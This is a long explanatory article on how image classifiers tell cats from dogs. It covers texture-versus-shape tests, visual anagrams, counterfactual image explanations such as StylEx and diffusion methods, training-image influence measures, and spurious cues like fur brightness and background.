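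| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76% | 80% | 22% | 86% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP's vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Smoothing the surfaces to remove texture left the standard ResNet-50 with 80% of its accuracy, while shuffling the tiles to remove local shape left it with only 28%. If the network had depended mainly on texture, the smoothing should have hurt it more. People also lost the most accuracy from the finer shuffling, but far less than the network did.

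The difference between the two ResNet-50s must come from training, since they have the same architecture. The modern recipe trains for longer and alters the training photographs more heavily, for example by pasting part of one picture into another. That may teach the network to use more kinds of evidence or, as the researchers acknowledge, may only accustom it to pictures in pieces. A newer design doesn't always help either. MobileNetV3, a small convolutional network for phones, did even worse without local shape than the standard ResNet-50.

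The exact figures also depend on the scoring rule, which counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the category a probability above 50%. When the researchers instead accepted whichever category scored highest, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% without local shape and 84% without texture. A ResNet-50 had also classified most of the photographs with great confidence. Such pictures probably contain plenty of evidence for the right answer, so losing one cue may reduce accuracy less than in a typical photograph.

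"Cat" was one of the 16 categories, but the paper doesn't report its score separately. It repeats the test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% of which depended more on local shape than on texture. Its examples of classes that relied unusually heavily on texture include a dog breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, but no domestic cats.

The closest evidence for cats comes from the Oxford-IIIT Pet set. For a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on this set, shuffling the images reduced accuracy the most, and smoothing them with a bilateral filter had little effect. This is surprising because Parkhi and colleagues identified cat breeds well from hand-designed measurements of fur, without using the shape of the face. But those measurements counted small patterns that may include bits of edges and markings, some of which a bilateral filter leaves in place.

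### Do the alterations isolate a single cue?

The comparison between 80% and 28% would be most convincing if smoothing removed all the texture and nothing else, and shuffling did the same for shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* measures how close they come with two scores. The texture score combines local variation in brightness with the amount of fine detail. The shape score compares the edges before and after the change. Both scores are 1 for an unaltered photograph.

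| Alteration | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 6 by 6 shuffle | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The bilateral filter therefore leaves about half the texture, whereas shuffling leaves less than a fifth of the shape. This difference in strength may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. The filter also removes some shape, which for a cat could include the whiskers. Gaussian blur removes more texture than the filter, but also more shape. It gave broadly similar results when the researchers used it to compare networks trained on different sets of pictures.

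Shuffling creates hard seams between tiles, which add fine detail. The texture score can't reflect any increase because the formula caps it at 1, so the score of 1.00 after shuffling doesn't show that the texture was unchanged.

To check whether the seams alone confuse the networks, the researchers copied them from a shuffled picture onto the unshuffled original. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% on pictures with only the seams and 7% on shuffled ones. The seams account for a large share of the loss, but shuffling clearly does further harm. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with only the seams and 35% with shuffling, so nearly all of its loss came from moving the tiles.

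Kim and colleagues also object that the suppression test doesn't fully account for low-level texture. They applied it to networks trained with methods meant to increase reliance on shape, and it did not show the shift towards shape that they expected. This counts against the test only if those methods do increase reliance on shape.

Given these objections, the evidence supports a narrower claim than either paper's title. A standard ResNet-50 can classify most of these photographs when their texture is much weaker, but it misclassifies most of them when their parts are cut up and moved. The experiment doesn't show how well it would classify them with no texture.

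### How both results can hold

The hybrids measure a classifier's preference, meaning which cue determines its answer when two cues disagree. Suppressing a cue in an otherwise normal picture measures reliance, meaning how much accuracy depends on that cue. A classifier can have a strong preference for a cue and still lose little accuracy when that cue is suppressed.

Suppose a classifier gives an animal 2 points if the shape matches and 3 points if the texture matches:

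| Picture | Points for cat | Points for elephant | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 2 + 3 = 5 | 0 | cat |
| Cat without texture | 2 | 0 | cat |
| Cat without shape | 3 | 0 | cat |
| Cat's shape, elephant's skin | 2 | 3 | elephant |

Suppose a classifier gives 2 points to the class that matches an image's shape and more than 2 to the class that matches its texture. Its shape bias would be 0% on hybrids, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, because texture would always outweigh shape. It would still keep all its accuracy on ordinary photographs with the texture removed, because the 2 points for shape would be enough to choose "cat" when no feature supports "elephant".

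This explains why a ResNet-50 can classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognise most animals with smoothed fur. It doesn't explain the large loss from shuffling, since the invented classifier would also recognise animals without their shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* suggests that the real network depends heavily on local shapes, which were wrongly counted as texture in the original experiment because the hybrids contained both. This is plausible for textures made of bottles or clocks. It is less convincing for elephant skin, which has wrinkles but no recognisable parts.

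### Which animals the cat has to beat

How much fur matters also depends on which other classes the classifier has to tell apart from cats. *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained small networks to tell apart only four kinds of animal at a time, then weakened the texture or blurred the edges in images of one kind.

When a classifier had to tell lions from cheetahs, tigers and cats, which have similar bodies but different coats, weakening the lions' texture hurt recognition more than blurring their edges. When it had to tell lions from bears, rabbits and monkeys, slightly blurring the edges hurt recognition more than weakening the texture. Heavy blurring reversed this second result because, according to Dai and colleagues, it created new edges instead of removing the old ones.

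In another pair of tests, weakening a pig's texture had less effect when the alternatives were a cat, a dog and a lion, which are also hairy, than when they were a hippopotamus, a walrus and a sea lion. Each test used only 50 validation images, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

An ImageNet classifier has to distinguish a tabby from a Persian cat, which differs mostly in its coat, and from 118 classes of dogs, many of which have similar fur. The results of Dai and colleagues suggest that the same network could rely mainly on fur in the first case and more on shape in the second, but none of these studies tested this for cats.

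### Recognising the whole arrangement

In the suppression test, the standard vision transformer scored about the same as the ResNet-50 with modern training, which is a convolutional network. The transformer might be expected to depend more on the shape of the whole animal, because it can combine distant patches from its first layer onwards. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, came closest to people. On the separate shape and texture pictures, Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in all the versions they tested of OpenCLIP, an openly available counterpart of CLIP, and of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. OpenCLIP had shown no clear preference for shape on the hybrids.

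None of these tests requires a network to use the whole arrangement of an object. Recognising the shape of one part, such as a cat's ear, may be enough. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which the parts alone can't give the answer. Each visual anagram is a set of 16 square tiles that can be arranged to form either of two objects, such as a wolf or an elephant. The test uses nine categories of object, including cats.

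An image generator makes both pictures together from the same tiles. It starts from noise and removes a little at each step. Each time, it computes one set of changes that would make the current image look more like a wolf, and another that would make the rearranged tiles look more like an elephant. It then moves the second set of changes back to the original positions and applies both.

A network scores a point only if it classifies both pictures correctly. Since their tiles are identical, a classifier that only counted patches of fur would give the same answer twice and score nothing. Guessing among nine categories would score a point about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9).

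| Network | Training | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | Class labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | Photographs without labels | 61.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP (ViT-G/14) | Pictures with captions | 77.8% |

The best of the 86 networks came close to human scores. SigLIP, a ViT-B/16 network trained on captions, did more than three times as well on the anagrams as the ViT-B/16 trained on class labels, although it classified slightly fewer ImageNet photographs correctly (75.0% against 76.4%). The two have nearly the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from training. But SigLIP also learned from far more pictures, so the comparison doesn't show whether the captions or the amount of data made the difference.

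BagNets serve as a check on the test. New patterns form at the seams between tiles, and a network might recognise an animal from these patterns without using the whole arrangement. BagNet-33 can detect patterns that cross a seam and classifies 61.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but it got only 5.5% of the anagram pairs right. The patterns at the seams therefore seem to provide little information about the animal.

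Training on stylised pictures greatly increased shape bias but barely improved anagram scores. Across all networks, shape bias accounted for about 41% of the variation in anagram scores. A network that classifies a cat with elephant skin as a cat may have learned to ignore texture, or to rely on edges and parts, without learning how a cat's parts are arranged.

The anagrams are synthetic paintings on a grey background, and they test whether a network can use the arrangement when it has to. A network with a high score might still recognise most photographs of cats from an ear or a patch of fur.

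Doshi and colleagues also looked for the source of this ability in DINOv2 by restricting which patches could exchange information. In one layer at a time, they let each patch draw only on patches up to one or two steps away, or only on patches further off. The anagram score fell sharply when they limited middle layers to nearby patches, but changed little when they limited them to distant ones. The nearby-patch restriction had less effect on the vision transformer trained on class labels, which already scored poorly on the anagrams.

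## What must change in a picture for a classifier to see a dog instead of a cat?

The experiments on shape and texture altered a whole cue across the entire picture. Counterfactual images allow narrower tests. Researchers start from a photograph that a classifier labels "cat" and look for the smallest change that switches the label to "dog". Because they measure the score again after the change, the result shows what the classifier uses and not just what it detects. A saliency map might highlight a cat's ears, but it wouldn't show whether their size, shape or colour matters. If folding the ears raises the dog score and nothing else in the picture has changed, their shape matters.

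*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) defines a counterfactual as the smallest semantically meaningful change that produces the desired output. Replacing the cat picture with a photograph of a dog would also switch the label, but the two pictures differ in so many ways that the swap doesn't show which difference mattered. Changes too faint for people to notice can switch the label too, but they aren't semantically meaningful. Most of the difficulty is in finding a change that is both small and meaningful.

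### Raising the dog score directly

The simplest method is gradient ascent on the dog logit, starting from a photograph of a cat. In *What do CNN neurons learn*, Dai (2020) tried this on a ResNet-18 trained to distinguish only the cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, which it did with 92.7% accuracy. After 100 rounds of very small steps, the pictures still looked like the same cats, but the network confidently labelled some of them as dogs. With larger steps and 1,000 rounds, shapes like dogs' heads appeared across the pictures.

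Dai guessed that heads appeared because cats and dogs have similar bodies, so the network distinguishes them by their heads. To check, he trained the same architecture on dogs and planes. Raising the dog logit in this network produced complete dogs, with torsos and legs. This supports the earlier finding that the evidence a classifier uses for one class depends on the other classes. However, Dai showed only five starting pictures for each network, four of which were cats for the cat-dog network and planes for the dog-plane network.

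Dai also gave the cat-dog network pictures from classes it wasn't trained on. It labelled 93.1% of ships, 91.9% of planes, 85.7% of frogs and every picture of random noise as cats. Horses were the only class it mostly labelled as dogs (72.5%). Since ships have neither ears nor fur, "cat" seems to be partly this network's default answer when it detects no dog features. If so, changing its label from cat to dog may require adding dog features, while changing it back may only require removing them. Raising the dog logit can't show which features count in favour of a cat.

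### Which changes count as small?

To keep the result close to the original, researchers usually add a penalty for distance. Williams, Katakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability*, write the common form of the search as

x′ = arg min ‖y′ − f(x̃)‖² + γ · ‖x − x̃‖²

Here x is the photograph, x̃ an altered version, f(x̃) the classifier's output for it, y′ the desired output and γ the weight given to closeness. The second term adds up the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture. Changing each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by one brightness level out of 255 gives a sum of 150,528. Redrawing an ear of 1,000 pixels might change 3,000 numbers by 50 levels each, which gives 7.5 million, about 50 times as much. The search therefore favours faint changes everywhere over a visibly different ear.

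Williams and colleagues replace this penalty with one based on the Mahalanobis distance, which reflects how pixels vary together in the training pictures. Suppose two neighbouring pixels vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9. Under the ordinary measure, brightening both by 10 levels carries the same penalty as brightening one and darkening the other by 10. Under the Mahalanobis distance, the second change carries 19 times the penalty of the first, because neighbouring pixels rarely differ like that. Smooth changes are therefore penalised less than fine grain.

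On small grey pictures of clothing, the new distance made the changes easier to recognise. When the search turned a bag into a T-shirt, the ordinary distance gave a noisy outline of sleeves and the new one gave clear sleeves, although the classifier labelled both as T-shirts with 99% confidence. But a more natural picture may also contain changes that weren't needed to switch the label. If a search of this kind gave a cat dropped ears and a longer muzzle, for example, the ears alone might have been enough. Williams and colleagues counted unnecessary changes on four non-image datasets, with mixed results. On a dataset of home-credit applications, the average rose from 1.8 to 6.9 per counterfactual.

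Another approach, described in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), takes its changes from real photographs. It pairs the original with a picture that the classifier assigns to the other class, then searches for a region of the second picture that, when pasted over a region of the first, pushes the classifier's answer towards that class. For a cat, this might mean pasting in a dog's ear. The method can't create faint artificial patterns, but the pasted ear brings its own colour and lighting, so its shape may not be the only thing that affects the score. The study also found that people learned to tell bird species apart better when they saw these counterfactuals as well as ordinary examples, though this doesn't show which features cat classifiers use.

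### StylEx: an image generator with controls

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) argues that pictures made by swapping patches often look unrealistic. Its system, StylEx, redraws the whole picture while changing one property at a time. StylEx builds on StyleGAN2, an image generator with thousands of internal numbers called style coordinates. Many of these control a single visible property, such as how far a mouth is open.

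An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns whatever helps it produce convincing pictures. It may have a control for the colour of the background and none for a detail on which the classifier depends. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and the generator uses this list and the classifier's output for the photograph to rebuild the picture. Training adjusts the encoder and generator to reduce a sum of four losses:

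loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

- L_adv is high when another network, the discriminator, can tell the generated pictures from photographs.
- L_reg is high when equal steps in the generator's input change the picture by very unequal amounts.
- L_rec compares the rebuilt picture with the photograph pixel by pixel and by visual similarity, and also compares the encoder's lists for the two.
- L_cls is high when the classifier gives the rebuilt picture different probabilities from the photograph.

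For example, if the classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of being a cat and the rebuilt picture only 60%, L_cls is about 0.31. If the probabilities match, L_cls is zero. The generator therefore can't leave out a detail that strongly affects the score, even if a person wouldn't notice it was missing.

A search called AttFind then looks for the controls that matter. To find those that make the classifier see a dog, it works as follows:

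1. Collect pictures that the classifier doesn't label "dog".
2. For each picture, turn each control up and then down, redraw the picture and record the change in the dog logit.
3. Average these changes over the pictures, and discard any control that raises the average in both directions.
4. Select the control and direction with the largest average rise.
5. Set aside the pictures in which this control alone raised the dog logit by more than a threshold, then repeat steps 2 to 4 on the rest.

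The search stops when it has found enough controls or has run out of pictures. In the invented example below, each number is the rise in the dog logit, and the threshold is 1.

| Change | Cat A | Cat B | Cat C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the ears | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Make the eyes rounder | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Open the mouth | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |

AttFind first selects the ears, then sets aside cats A and B. Only cat C remains, so AttFind selects the mouth next, although rounder eyes have a larger average effect over all three cats. Setting cats aside lets AttFind find features that matter to only some pictures, but it also means the order of the controls doesn't rank them by overall effect.

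### Mouths, ears and eyes

Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to a small convolutional network that separated AFHQ's cats from its dogs with at least 95% accuracy. The supplement to *Explaining in Style* lists the top four attributes as an open mouth, dropped or pointed ears, eye circumference and eye shape. In *Introducing StylEx*, Lang and Mosseri (2022) list folded ears first, an open mouth fourth and slit-like pupils fifth. Lang and Mosseri's numbering may come from a single picture, so we can't conclude from either list that mouths matter more than ears.

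Lang and colleagues tested whether people could recognise what each control changed. They showed participants two animations of the same control acting on different pictures, then asked which of two further animations showed that control, so guessing would be right half the time. Participants answered correctly 93.3% of the time for the top six cat-dog controls, compared with 65% for controls that an earlier method had selected from an ordinary StyleGAN2.

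Other participants watched a control change images and described the most prominent change in one to four words. In the published cat-dog examples, all five descriptions of one control mentioned ears, all five of another mentioned eyes or pupils, and four of five of a third mentioned the mouth. *[Re] Explaining in Style* (van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues, 2022) repeated this task with 30 people. For one control, 90% used the word "ear"; 73% used "mouth" for a second and 73% used "eye" for a third.

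Changing a recognisable control may have little effect on a classifier's decision. Lang and colleagues therefore took 1,000 random pictures for each classifier and measured how often changing up to ten controls reversed its decision.

| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | StylEx |
|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Perceived age of a person | 93.0% | 93.9% |
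| Disease in pictures of the retina | 0.0% | 100% |

Changing ten of StylEx's controls together reversed only a quarter of the cat-dog decisions, while changing 40 reversed 94%. Lang and colleagues attribute this to the large visual differences between cats and dogs. The classifier does respond to mouths, ears and eyes, but when they change, other features are usually enough to keep its decision the same. The remaining controls might affect the muzzle, the fur or the outline of the face, but the list of four doesn't cover them.

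A second replication, also called *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found that generated pictures became less like real ones, on a standard statistical measure, as more attributes were changed. Its models worked at a much lower resolution, so the size of the effect may differ at higher resolutions. Still, some of the reversals that required changing 40 controls may reflect how the classifier treats odd-looking pictures rather than what it uses in ordinary ones.

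### What the edited faces can't show

AFHQ contains only close-ups of faces, so StylEx could not find a tail or a sofa among the classifier's features. It found mouths, ears and eyes in a classifier whose training images showed little else. An ImageNet classifier, trained on photos of whole animals in rooms and gardens, might depend on quite different features.

A single control can also change several features at once. Opening a cat's mouth reveals teeth and a pink tongue, and it lengthens the lower face. In the replication by van de Geijn and colleagues, 16% of participants used the word "tongue" for the mouth control. The change in score measures the effect of the whole edit, so it doesn't show whether the classifier responds to the open jaw or the pink tongue. The user studies can't resolve this, because participants were asked only for the most prominent change. A researcher could recolour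 the tongue while keeping the mouth open and measure the score again.

The generator can also reveal only features it can draw. In the retina results, the generator produced only healthy eyes when it was trained without the classifier, so no control could reverse a decision. Including the classifier in training fixed this, but L_cls only requires the generator to preserve the classifier's output. If the classifier relies on a very fine pattern in a cat's fur, the generator might keep the score correct by exaggerating another feature.

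Dogs often pant in photographs and cats rarely do, so an open mouth predicts the label "dog" in the training set, even though it isn't part of what makes an animal a dog. This is an example of what Lang and Mosseri mean when they write that the method "explains a classifier, not reality". A classifier that relies on this cue may have more trouble with a yawning cat.

Independent checks of the cat-dog result are limited. Lang and colleagues released a trained model only for perceived age, and they told van de Geijn and colleagues that training StylEx took about a week on eight graphics processors. The replication by van de Geijn and colleagues recovered the same top attributes for the age classifier but couldn't test the cat-dog one. Its descriptions of ears and mouths presumably come from the original animations. They confirm that people recognise these changes, but not that a newly trained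 generator would produce them again.

### Counterfactuals from diffusion models

Since 2022, most new methods have used diffusion models, the kind of image generator behind the visual anagrams. To turn a tabby into a beagle, a program adds some noise to the photograph and then removes it step by step, using the classifier's gradient at each step to steer the picture towards "beagle". The diffusion model keeps the result realistic. This matters because, as an explainer by Machine Learning for Science illustrates, pasting cats' ears all over a picture might make a classifier label it "cat" even though no animal looks like that.

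*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to any ImageNet classifier, so it can be used on whole animals and on all five domestic-cat classes. An ordinary classifier's gradient could steer the picture towards trivial changes with no visible meaning, so the method restricts the steering with a second classifier, trained to withstand small adversarial changes. The finished picture therefore depends on both classifiers. If a tabby gains floppy ears, the ears may partly reflect what the second classifier uses.

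*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second classifier by first using a saliency method to choose the region to change. This keeps the edit local, but it can't reveal a feature outside that region.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested these altered pictures on other networks. Most of the classifiers under study classified the pictures as the target class, but the other networks usually did not, with agreement well below 50% for most pairs of classifiers. The study concludes that most of its classifiers rely on features that aren't essential to the class. If one network labels a realistic altered picture "dog", most others may still label it "cat". The visible changes are therefore informative about that network, but they are not necessarily all general features of dogs.

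Diffusion counterfactuals also tend to change every feature that helps change the classifier's answer at once. A tabby that becomes a beagle may have new ears, a longer muzzle and a different coat, and the final score doesn't show how much each contributed. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) address this in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* by letting users switch named concepts on and off. Their method does this by building the classifier into the generator, so it explains that built-in classifier and not an existing one such as InceptionV1.

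Other work from 2026 mainly improves how the pictures are edited. *FiRe* (2026) predicts clean pictures directly, because earlier methods either needed many steps to produce a picture clean enough to classify or used rough estimates that made the classifier's gradients unstable. *CLEAR* (2026) aims to leave the rest of the picture intact. *CounterFlow* (2026) was evaluated on handwritten digits and the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10.

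Researchers can also test a cue by adding edited pictures to the training data. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) added 100 edited faces to the training data of classifiers for age and gender. The age classifier's accuracy rose from 68% to 96% when the added faces had been edited to have bangs. A similar experiment could add cats with open mouths and dogs with closed mouths to AFHQ. If opening a cat's mouth then no longer raised the dog score, the original classifier had probably learned the cue from how people photograph their pets.

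## What do classifiers learn from their training images besides the cat?

Editing a photograph can show which features a classifier uses, but not how it came to use them. A classifier learns its features from its training images, so researchers also study those images. They look for the individual images that an answer depends on, and for patterns across the whole collection that the classifier has learned to use, such as most of the cats being on sofas.

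### Removing one training image

The direct way to find out whether a training image matters is to train the classifier again without it. One comparison isn't enough, because training starts from random weights and two runs on the same images give different networks. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, therefore define the influence of training image i on test image j as a difference between two probabilities:

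influence(i, j) = P(network trained with i classifies j correctly) − P(network trained without i classifies j correctly)

For example, if 90 of 100 networks trained with a certain picture recognise a Siamese cat, but only 60 of 100 trained without it do, the picture has an influence of 0.3 on the Siamese.

Measuring this directly for a set of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the images. Each image was missing from the training data of about 30% of the networks, so they could use the same networks to estimate the influence of every image. They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

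"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" reports 1,641 pairs of ImageNet images in which including a training image raised the network's chance of correctly labelling a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The count covers only training images that the network had partly memorised, meaning that it was much less likely to label them correctly when they were left out of training. The pairs included 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, and 1,298 of these were paired with only one training image. The two pictures in a pair usually looked alike. Pairs with an effect above 40 percentage points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

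Removing all the influential training images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 45.4% on the test images they influenced, but only from 76.1% to 73.5% on the whole test set. A classifier might similarly depend on one or two photographs to recognise an unusual cat, such as a hairless Sphynx. This is an inference, since CIFAR-100 has no class for domestic cats.

A network may have learned from an image even if that image's influence is near zero. If a hundred training images show tabbies on sofas, removing any one of them changes little, but removing all of them might change a great deal.

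### Predicting an answer from the training set

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, measure the effects of groups of images. For each test image, they fit a rule that predicts a network's output from a list of the images in its training set. The output is the margin, which is the logit for the correct class minus the highest logit for any other class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. The rule, called a datamodel, is a weighted sum:

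predicted margin = θ₀ + Σᵢ θᵢ · zᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if the training set includes image i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight θᵢ is how much including the image raises or lowers the margin.

In an invented example, the test image shows a tabby on a red sofa, and only three training images affect it. A researcher trains four networks with different selections of these three:

| Network | Another tabby on the sofa | Black cat on a lawn | Beagle on the sofa | Margin |
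|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | included | included | left out | 4.5 |
| 2 | included | left out | included | 1.5 |
| 3 | left out | included | included | −0.5 |
| 4 | left out | left out | left out | 0.5 |

The average margin is 3 with the other tabby and 0 without it, so its weight is 3. The same calculation gives 1 for the black cat and −2 for the beagle, and the constant θ₀ is 0.5. For a network trained on all three, the predicted margin is 0.5 + 3 + 1 − 2 = 2.5. The beagle has a negative weight, perhaps because networks trained on it learned to associate the sofa with dogs.

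The example also shows why it helps to use the margin. If the researcher recorded only whether each answer was correct, the black cat and the beagle would both have an estimated influence of −0.5, although the black cat raises the margin.

A real datamodel for CIFAR-10 has 50,000 weights. To fit them, Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small ResNets, each on a random half of the training images. The fitting procedure penalises large weights, which leaves many weights at zero. The datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of networks trained on new random halves. Surprisingly, a simple sum can predict the result of this complicated process, and the researchers write that they have little justification for why it should.

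The rules also predicted what would happen when the researchers removed chosen images from the full training set. The researchers tested this on 300 pictures, 30 from each of ten classes, including cats and dogs. For about half of these pictures, removing 250 or fewer training images was enough to make the networks misclassify the picture on average (the paper's summary gives a figure below 200). For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough. Changing labels had a stronger effect than removing images, and mislabelling 35 chosen images was enough for half of the pictures. These figures combine all ten classes, so they don't show whether it is easier to cause errors on cats than on, for example, ships.

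The removed images were those that helped most with one particular picture. Without them, the networks didn't learn enough from the remaining images, which still included thousands of cats, to classify that picture correctly. The results also don't mean that a network learned to recognise cats from 250 images.

The training images with the largest positive weights in a datamodel usually look like the test picture and belong to its class, while those with the largest negative weights look similar but belong to other classes. For a white cat, the positive weights might go to other white cats and the negative ones to a few white dogs. The datamodel assigns weights to whole images, so it can't show whether colour, pose or background made an image influential.

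Classifiers may also get some help from training images that nearly duplicate test images. For about 10% of CIFAR-10's test images, most of the people who checked judged that a training image showed the same scene. When a network correctly labels a cat in one of these test images, we may learn little about how it recognises unfamiliar cats.

Training hundreds of thousands of networks is impractical for large classifiers. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) trains only a handful and approximates each with a simpler model, which makes it possible to calculate the effect of removing a training image without retraining. On CIFAR-10, this method predicted the outputs of retrained networks as well as datamodels did, in a hundredth to a thousandth of the computing time. Park and colleagues argue that such predictions are a better test of a method than looking at the training images it selects,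 because a training image can closely resemble a test picture but have little effect on how networks classify that picture.

### Dark cats and bright dogs

Researchers can test whether a classifier can learn a particular cue by linking that cue to the label. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) did this with fur brightness in *Learning Not to Learn*. They sorted the 25,000 training pictures from Kaggle's Dogs vs Cats competition into bright animals, dark animals and ambiguous ones, such as dalmatians. They then made one training set of 10,047 pictures with only bright dogs and dark cats, and another of 6,738 with only dark dogs and bright cats.

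A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was trained further on one of two image sets that link brightness to label in opposite ways. It was then tested on the other set and on the competition's own test pictures, which include light and dark examples of each animal.

| Training pictures | Method | Reversed set | Competition's test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright dogs, dark cats | Ordinary training | 75.0% | 92.5% |
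| | Grey pictures | 83.7% | 94.8% |
| | Training to ignore colour | 90.3% | 96.4% |
| Dark dogs, bright cats | Ordinary training | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| | Grey pictures | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| | Training to ignore colour | 87.3% | 93.8% |

A network that used only brightness would get every picture in the reversed set wrong. The ordinary networks got two thirds to three quarters right, so they had learned to use brightness but also relied on other features. Their earlier training on ImageNet probably helped, because it had given them features for recognising animals. Converting the pictures to grey helped only partly, because dark fur is still dark in grey.

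For the last method, Kim and colleagues added a second network and trained it to predict the picture's colours from the classifier's features. They trained the classifier so that its features made colour hard to predict but kept cats and dogs easy to tell apart. The improvement shows that even the biased pictures contained enough other evidence to separate the animals. Ordinary training hadn't fully used this evidence, because relying on brightness also lowered the loss.

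The results on the competition's test set are less certain. Its labels aren't public, so Kim and colleagues treated the answers of another network, trained on all 25,000 pictures, as correct. The figures for the reversed sets use the real labels.

Before the researchers separated the pictures, brightness was a much weaker cue than in the biased training sets. Of the 16,785 animals that they sorted as bright or dark, about 60% were bright dogs or dark cats, so a rule that labelled bright animals as dogs and dark ones as cats would be right about 60% of the time on these pictures. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to use brightness, but it doesn't show how far an ordinary cat-dog classifier relies on it.

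*Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (2021) varied the link between fur colour and species. It started with only light dogs and dark cats, then raised the share of dark dogs and light cats in steps of ten percentage points until all the dogs were dark and all the cats were light. Its method for reducing bias reached its highest accuracy on a balanced test set, 87.5%, when 40% of the dogs were dark. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) built similar sets with less manual work by using LLaVA 1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures, to identify which animals had dark fur.

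A well-known classifier that used snow to tell wolves from huskies was also trained on a deliberately biased set. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) used 20 training pictures, chosen so that every wolf, and no husky, had snow behind it. On 60 more pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The experiment tested whether people would notice that the classifier was bad, so it isn't evidence that networks usually learn to identify wolves by snow.

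### Cats on beds and dogs with surfboards

A classifier can link a cat's surroundings to the label "cat" in the same way as it links the cat's fur. In *MetaShift*, Liang and Zou (2022) used existing lists of the objects in each photograph to group the photographs into sets such as "cat with sink" and "dog with surfboard". They also measured the distance between sets, counting sets that share many photographs as close together, so cats with sinks are close to cats with taps.

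In one experiment, researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 400 photographs. The cats were always on sofas or beds, while the dogs' surroundings varied. The test set contained 129 photographs of dogs with shelves.

| Dogs in the training set | Distance from dogs with shelves | Test dogs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| With cabinets or beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| With bags or boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
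| With benches or bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| With boats or surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

The last network did much worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. It labelled about three quarters of the dogs as cats, presumably because all the indoor animals in its training set were cats. Liang and Zou also tried four training methods designed to cope with new surroundings, but the best reached only 34.1% accuracy with the same photographs.

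Every test picture showed a dog, so the results don't show whether the last network would have labelled outdoor cats as dogs. The change in surroundings may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because the dogs themselves may have differed between the sets. For example, dogs on boats are more likely to be wet or far from the camera.

A second experiment used a less extreme mixture. Most of the 1,700 training pictures showed indoor cats or outdoor dogs, and a small share showed outdoor cats or indoor dogs. Outdoor cats and indoor dogs made up half of the 576 test pictures.

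| Exceptions in the training set | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| 6% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| 1% | 75.9% | 56.2% |

A network that used only the surroundings would score 50% on average and 0% on the exceptions. Even with 17 exceptions in 1,700 pictures, the network did considerably better, so it must also have learned features of the animals. But its accuracy on the group it classified least accurately fell by 15 points as the exceptions became rarer.

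Liang and Zou also measured how the loss changed for separate groups of cat and dog pictures after each training step. Training on indoor cats tended to raise the loss for indoor dogs, and training on indoor dogs tended to raise it for indoor cats, because the two groups have the same surroundings but different labels.

However, such conflicts may be useful. For one group of mostly outdoor dogs, training on indoor dogs helped more than training on outdoor dogs pictured with trucks. Liang and Zou suggest that conflicting pictures force the network to learn features that work in other surroundings.

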